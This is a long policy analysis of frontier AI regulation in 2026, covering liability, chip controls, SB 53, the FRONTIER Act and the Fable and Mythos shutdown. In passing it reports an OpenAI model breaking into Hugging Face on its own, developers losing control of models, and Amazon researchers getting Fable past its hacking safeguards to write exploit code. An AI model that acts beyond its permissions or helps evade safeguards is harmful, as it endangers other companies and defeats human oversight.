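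Public statements alone are weak evidence of an antitrust conspiracy. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to set out facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, which should cover a petition like "Pacing the Frontier". But a private promise among four companies to cap their training compute would be much harder to defend, and a company's lawyers may advise it to avoid even a conversation that could look like such a promise.

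In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which safety discussions they would not challenge, but customers could still sue. An exemption would give companies stronger protection, but they might use safety meetings to coordinate on prices or shut out new competitors.

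The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies a narrow exemption from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. A House draft in June 2026 would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A similar law for AI could let developers warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. Letting them agree on a limit to how fast they advance would be a much larger exemption. If CAISI imposed the limit under the SAFE AI Act, the companies would need no exemption, because they would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

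### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to other people, which changes what precautions are worth buying. Suppose a monitoring system costs $30 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $2 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. It prevents an average of

(0.03 − 0.01) × $2 billion = $40 million

of harm a year, so it is worth having. A company that expects to pay for all the harm will buy it. If victims usually recover only half their losses, the system saves the company $20 million, and the company does better to go without.

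Liability has an advantage over most of the rules in the SAFE AI Act: the government doesn't have to know which precautions work, because the company has a reason to find out. But victims have to discover what harmed them and prove it. Hugging Face found out whose models had attacked it when OpenAI admitted they were its own. The victims of a biological attack might never learn that the attackers had help from a chatbot.

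The legal standard also determines what victims have to prove. Under a duty of care, like the one in the Senate draft that Stan described, they generally have to show that the developer failed to act with reasonable care, which is hard while the industry is still working out what that means. Under strict liability, they need to prove only that the model caused the harm. The SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions sounds closer to strict liability. The rule fits cases where a model breaks into another company on its own better than cases where a criminal deliberately uses the model as a tool.

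Liability is weakest against the largest risks. A company worth $200 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and its shareholders lose no more than they would in a $200 billion one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The company would in effect pay in advance for the disaster it risked. Judges and juries would have to estimate how close a small accident came to being a huge one, with hardly any data.

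Existing state laws rely on fines. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions on its way through the California legislature. State frontier AI laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A fine of that size is trivial for a company that spends billions a year on chips. The House draft of June 2026, which its sponsor has since revised, allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one violation that lasted a year.

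Lawmakers could also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that may have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect the developer, insist on precautions and charge more if the developer is careless. The operator of an American nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion, so each has a financial interest in how the others run their plants. Federal law limits the industry's liability beyond the fund, so the public still bears the largest risks.

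Insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has few. One faulty model could also cause thousands of claims on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. If private insurers won't sell the cover, a law requiring it amounts to a ban, unless the government provides the insurance and judges the risk itself.

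### Customers, staff and commercial pressure

Governments also buy AI, and could refuse to buy from careless developers. OpenAI's proposed federal framework includes such a "procurement gate". The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the gate relies on evaluation methods and other materials that don't yet exist. Even with good tests, the threat of losing contracts works only on a company that wants them. A developer with hundreds of millions of private customers might rather give up federal sales than delay a model, and an agency that already depended on the model would be reluctant to stop using it.

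Employees usually know about a problem before any inspector does. Whistleblower laws encourage them to report dangers by forbidding retaliation against those who do. These laws matter more at AI companies than at most employers because many employees hold valuable shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit paperwork to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox exposed it.

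SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovered a danger might not qualify, and an outside contractor would not. The protection also only reduces what an employee loses by speaking up, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, so an AI whistleblower would get at most $300,000 under that formula, which is little compared with the value of the shares some researchers own.

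A regulator could also look at how companies pay their managers. British banks can take back senior bankers' bonuses for at least seven years if misconduct or bad risk management comes to light. An AI company could similarly hold back part of an executive's shares until a model had been in use for several years. This might make executives more careful about releasing a model early, but it might also give them a stronger reason to hide an incident.

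All these incentives compete with strong commercial pressure to release models quickly. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that developers recoup much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasted six months, a 30-day delay would take up about a sixth of it. A fine or damages award has to be large and likely enough to outweigh the value of that month. A rule that delayed every leading developer equally would hurt each one less, since their rivals' models would also arrive later.

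### Controlling access to chips and data centres

Cloud companies can see who rents their computers. A "know your customer" rule, like the one for banks, would require them to verify each large customer's identity and find out who owns it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to run such checks on their foreign customers and to report any that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

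A provider can roughly estimate a customer's training compute from how many chips the customer rents and for how long, without looking at the customer's code. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 30,000 chips would take a little over three months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a provider could easily distinguish a customer training at that scale from a small business.

The customer could rent 10,000 chips from each of three providers, so that none saw the whole run, or rent through several shell companies. Providers would have to send their records to a central office, which could add them together. The checks would also miss developers that own their data centres, among them Google, Meta and xAI. The government would need reports from these developers themselves or from their chip suppliers.

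Chips are a better place to apply pressure because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A government that controlled sales could offer the newest chips only to developers that accepted inspections and met security standards, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes. The United States has tried something similar abroad since 2024, letting approved foreign data centres import advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they agree to security conditions and on-site reviews.

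Export-control law doesn't generally cover sales from one American company to another, so Congress would have to create a new power to restrict domestic sales. That power would also have to cover chips that a developer designs for itself, as Google does. Officials who could cut off a company's chips might use that power to punish political opponents or reward friends. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make that harder.

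Sellers can also lose track of their chips. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips that went to Megaspeed.

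Technology could help with the counting. A trusted server can send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds can't be much more than 200 kilometres away, and so can't be in China. But the method shows only where the chip is. A customer in China could still use it over the internet, so location checks would need to be combined with customer checks.

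Control over new chips would not immediately affect a developer that already had plenty. A company with several hundred thousand chips could refuse the conditions attached to new ones and keep training for years on those it had, falling behind only as its rivals bought faster chips. To stop the training sooner, the government would need authority over the data centre.

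## Whom do existing laws and the FRONTIER Act cover?

Most laws that apply to frontier developers combine the two approaches, as SB 53 does, but they differ in how much a company's size matters. American states impose more requirements on the richest companies, whereas the EU's test depends only on the model.

| Law | Trigger | Duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Model: more than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Mostly on the model: evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
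| California's SB 53 | Model: more than 10^26 FLOP. Developer: revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | On both: a company-wide safety framework and a report on each model | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | On both, much as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Model, with a revenue test for large developers | On both, along similar lines | Between $1 million and $3 million, the range for state frontier laws | January 1, 2027, under the state's default rule for bills passed in May |

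### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the European market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the threshold as sufficient but not necessary. The numerical test in President Biden's 2023 order was both necessary and sufficient, so the order's reporting rules did not cover general-purpose models below its threshold.

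The provider must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the model and the hardware from intruders. These duties concern individual models, but a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds company-wide ones. Companies that sign its safety chapter adopt a framework for all their systemic-risk models, assign responsibility for risk among their managers, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it.

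Signatories must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The American laws leave out harmful manipulation. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

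OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly adopted a model-based law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

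SB 1047 also attached its duties to individual models. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might become just as dangerous.

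State legislators then shifted their emphasis from liability toward transparency, according to Carnegie Endowment's (2025) review of bills in California, New York and Michigan. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It allows a developer to release any model, provided the developer publishes the required information and, if it is large, follows its own framework.

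Every frontier developer in California must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But the statute's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company can't be fined under it for failing to report an incident.

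### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version used a different test for coverage, based on how much a company had spent on compute for its frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws use revenue only to define the "large" tier, so a company is not covered, whatever its revenue, until it trains a big enough model.

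The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, so companies that operate in both states will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline. The New York law also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

Illinois followed in May 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office groups SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related state safety laws. Because the laws are similar, a company can use one framework to meet most of the requirements in all three states. They also share a gap, since none of them covers dangerous models below the compute threshold.

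### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Seven weeks later they introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, a pace that the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* called fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

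The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with the same compute threshold as California's law and adds two tiers for companies with more money. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
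| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, pay for a yearly audit, and report quarterly on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed independent verifier, which reports at least every six months |

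All these sums, including those for revenue, are three-year totals. A company meets the large tier's spending test if it spends an average of $333 million a year, a third of the $1 billion a year that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. The top tier's test requires an average of about $3.3 billion a year. Companies have to repeat the calculation every month.

Under the bill, money counts toward the spending trigger when a company pays or owes it, even if the company's accounts spread the cost over several years. But the money must be "attributable" to developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, so companies would still have to split the cost of chips they also use for other purposes.

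Affiliates' money counts too, which should stop a company from avoiding coverage by splitting itself up. But the definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. Judges might read the definition more broadly, though Congress could fix the problem with a few words.

The revenue test creates a larger gap. A laboratory that spends $5 billion on research and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its models were. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to release no product before superintelligence. If such a company trained a model above the threshold, it would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework. It also would not have to publish reports on its models, because that duty begins only when a developer makes a model available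 to others.

The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years. The official is supposed to set them so that the law covers all developers whose work poses catastrophic risk and no others, but the bill doesn't allow the official to lower them. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold.

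### What the companies would have to do

For frontier developers in the lowest tier, the main improvement over SB 53 is that they would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. If OpenAI's internal research model was above the compute threshold, the company would have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of the model.

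Large developers would write their own frameworks, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary. An outside auditor would check every year whether each developer had followed its framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit.

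These companies would also have to register and pay a fee before developing or running a frontier model. Registration resembles a licence to operate, except that the bill gives officials no discretion to refuse it. Each company would have to tell officials who owns it and whom to contact, and officials could seek a penalty of $10,000 for each day it operated unregistered.

The top tier's independent verifier would have a harder job than the auditor. If a company's framework promised one afternoon of testing whether a model would help with biological weapons, the auditor could confirm that the company had run the tests, but the verifier would have to consider whether one afternoon was enough. Verifiers would examine internal use of models as well as releases, and could demand unredacted records and interviews with staff.

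The verifier would judge the company's precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is less demanding than it sounds. If a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

and the model would pass. It would pass even if the company could halve the danger for $100 million and chose not to. A better test would also require every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

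A verifier could recommend such a precaution, and the company would have 14 days to reply, saying what it had done or planned to do. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its report. It has no separate fine for rejecting the advice, but leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when companies must take corrective action. Those rules would largely determine how strict the top tier was.

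Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that competing verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. The bill tries to stop verifiers from winning business by being lenient. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored it. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the bill would have to rely mainly on the threat of losing a licence to deter leniency.

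Companies that broke the reporting or verification rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. Both the federal government and state attorneys general who chose to receive the companies' reports could sue.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to developers in all three tiers. If a verifier found such a risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

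The Secretary could issue a first order based on a preliminary finding. The company would normally get a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent. If the Secretary served the order on March 1, the company would have until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The first order would expire by April 15. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would need to issue a final order by then, with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making new findings.

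At the hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of showing "adequate evidence" for the order. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but before one was issued, courts could hear only constitutional claims. If judges treated releasing a model as speech, a wait of up to 45 days for ordinary review might be hard to defend under *Freedman v. Maryland*.

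An order would also cover versions of the model that the company fine-tuned or compressed, and new models that it trained largely on the old one's outputs. This avoids most arguments about whether an update has created a new model. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official, including the President, could use a different law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers a predictable procedure but prevent the government from improvising with other laws, such as export controls.

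### State laws and Trahan's revision

The June draft would have restricted state AI laws for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's wording could override all three state frontier laws and others. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

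The July bill was narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers. Trahan's office acknowledged that the clause was aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

The wording might not achieve this aim. SB 53 was already in force when the sponsors introduced the bill, so California could argue that the law's obligations weren't "new". The companies would reply that the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, which would mean little if the clause didn't cover existing ones.

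The clause would also protect companies that the federal rules did not cover, because it applies to anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. A state could not require safety reports from developers of smaller but dangerous models, even though federal law would not require them either.

Trahan later revised the bill and published a summary on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The most important change, Hashim and colleagues report, is that the new version would not override stronger state laws. California could therefore keep SB 53 and add to it, and companies might have to follow both federal and state rules. The revision keeps the verifiers and the power to block models but does not include binding federal safety standards.

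The change may lose the bill political support. A single national set of rules was a large part of the original version's appeal to the companies and to Republicans who wanted to limit state regulation. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. It shares much of the FRONTIER Act's structure, and both have outside evaluators examine developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The two differ mainly in who controls the evaluators and how the government could stop a model.

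Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Department would license verifiers and could revoke their licences. Anthropic's draft would instead let evaluators certify themselves, and Commerce could not set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Bullock warned that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

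Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would take effect as soon as the company received it, and any court challenge would come later.

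Anthropic's approach would give companies more protection from an official who acted on weak evidence or for political reasons. Hashim suggests that Anthropic is cautious because of how the government has treated it. But the court would need time to hear the case, and a developer could publish a model's weights before the court ruled. A better compromise would let an emergency order take effect at once, then require a judge to review it within a few days.

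Anthropic's draft would also override the three state laws and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Since Commerce couldn't set standards either, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

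### Three invented companies

Three invented companies show how much the choice of trigger matters. All of them offer their models in Europe and California.

- Company A has $40 million in annual revenue, has spent $300 million on AI and has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Company B has $6 billion in annual revenue and spent $2 billion on AI last year. Its largest model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP.
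- Company C has $20 billion in annual revenue, has spent $15 billion on AI over 36 months and has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP.

| Rule | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer, with the lighter duties | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Lowest tier | Not covered | Very large frontier developer |
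| $1 billion of AI spending a year | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

Company C is easy to classify because its model, revenue and spending all exceed the relevant thresholds. Its spending averages $5 billion a year, so it would almost certainly meet a $1 billion annual test too.

The EU covers all three because each has a model above 10^25 FLOP. If B's largest model had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption would not apply, and the EU would cover the model only if the Commission designated it. The maximum EU fine for C would be 3 percent of its $20 billion annual revenue, or $600 million. For A, it would be €15 million, which is more than a third of the company's annual revenue. SB 53 would limit C's fine to $1 million per violation and would not allow any fine against A.

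A and B get opposite results under the American rules. A has built a very large model cheaply, so it meets the compute threshold but not the spending trigger. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to publish a report on the model, and the Secretary could suspend the model in an emergency, but A would not need a safety framework or a verifier. Even if A had spent $300 million in each of the last three years, its $900 million total would fall just short of the large tier.

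B might be spending its money on work that doesn't need a huge training run, such as reinforcement learning for smaller models. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would cover B, and the Secretary of Commerce could not use an emergency order against its models even with good evidence that they were dangerous. A spending trigger would cover B and let the government ask what it was building.

A law could cover both companies by applying to any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or spent $1 billion a year. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers instead apply only to developers that have a large model, high revenue and high spending, so a company that fails any one of these tests avoids the heavier duties.

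If B instead started training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would become a large frontier developer under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, because both cover developers that have begun training such a model. If its AI spending over 36 months were still below $10 billion, it would stay out of the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Once the Act was fully in force, B would have 90 days to publish its framework. With 100,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it would finish the training run in about 58 days, about a month before the framework was due.

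## What happened when the US government used both approaches informally in 2026?

The Trump administration acted without waiting for Congress to pass a frontier AI law. In June it restricted particular models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September it got six companies to promise changes in how they manage risk.

### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced that Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The review covers only cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

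A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. Those partners get the model only after the 30 days, so the public may wait longer than a month. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licence for developing or releasing models. According to an analysis on the legal website Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created one unless a statute authorized it.

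Developers can't check a model against a secret test, but they can calculate its training compute. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a rougher threshold based on compute or capability, so that developers would at least know whether to expect a review.

### The Fable and Mythos shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, they share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against hacking, while Mythos was for selected organizations. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

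At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone that night.

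Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it used export controls only after the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's, which is much milder.

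Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any such technique, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued that such abilities were already widely available, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

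The partner was Amazon, which is also a large investor in Anthropic. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. That sounds more serious than Anthropic's first description, but it doesn't come close to proving that Fable gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Without the government's own technical assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown was justified.

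In late June, officials let Anthropic offer Mythos to some trusted American organizations. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable became publicly available again on July 1. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the behaviour Amazon reported and sends those requests to another model. It had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. In his letter to the company, Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

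A restriction on two models therefore led to something like supervision of their developer. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still working with officials on which organizations could use Mythos.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related regulations, which let the Commerce Department require a licence for a particular export by sending a private letter to a single company. The method is fast because it avoids the usual public rulemaking. Officials had used it to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein, nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

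Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in the legal argument. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but his letter covered foreigners from everywhere. It is also unclear whether answering a customer's question exports anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company releases the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

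The department could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the regulations don't count giving someone ordinary compiled software as this kind of export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it. On that reasoning, a conversation with Fable wouldn't be an export just because a customer might distil the model.

Rozenshtein considers the government's authority at least plausible. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to develop equipment for cyberattacks. That argument better supports blocking those answers than blocking every foreign user. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it.

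The government's legal case was strongest for employees who worked directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But keeping Anthropic's foreign researchers away from them might have made the flaw harder to fix. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts had less reason to settle the legal question.

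### OpenAI's limited release

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, citing security concerns, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it offered the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

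No order or licence requirement compelled OpenAI to do this. The company described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, Fortune (2026) noted. But Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said it did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The restriction covered all three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna). OpenAI said Terra was competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already public, and cost half as much. A rule based on new dangerous capabilities might not have covered Terra, though officials may have had a good reason to delay it.

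OpenAI waited 13 days for the administration to approve a wider launch of GPT-5.6, under a process that didn't formally exist. The approval came on July 8, and the model became public the next day. Coleman (2026) points out in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that this was weeks before the government finished its framework for reviewing such models.

### Why critics call it licensing

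Adam Conner, of the liberal Center for American Progress, thinks the review is voluntary only in name. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government now sets the standards models must meet, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public can use them. OpenAI may have been free to refuse, but it had just seen officials force Anthropic's best models off the market.

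People with different politics had already reached a similar conclusion. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system involuntary preapproval. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the request to OpenAI that the government had begun a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

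The administration says companies take part by choice. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to promote innovation and strengthen cybersecurity, and the order explicitly disclaims licensing. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that its models would be diverted, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On this view, the controls were a temporary response to a specific danger.

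"Licensing" describes Anthropic's case almost literally, since Lutnick required the company to apply for a licence. The word fits OpenAI's case only if refusing would have brought the company similar treatment, which nobody has tested. Neither company had the protections that a licensing statute would normally provide, such as published grounds for denying a licence, a deadline for the decision and a clear way to appeal.

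The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, can see the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Officials told companies that it would exclude open-source models, Coleman reports. That exemption covers the models that nobody can recall after release. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

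It makes sense to keep some cyber tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. A columnist for Semafor suggests that officials have little to hide because they are still working out how to evaluate these models. Neither is a reason to keep the rules for choosing trusted partners secret. Conner imagines a president giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. Nobody has reported such a case, but under the current system the public might not find out if it happened.

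### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The administration's agreement on company practices was much more public. On September 29, after meeting Trump at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that officials announced no means of enforcing it.

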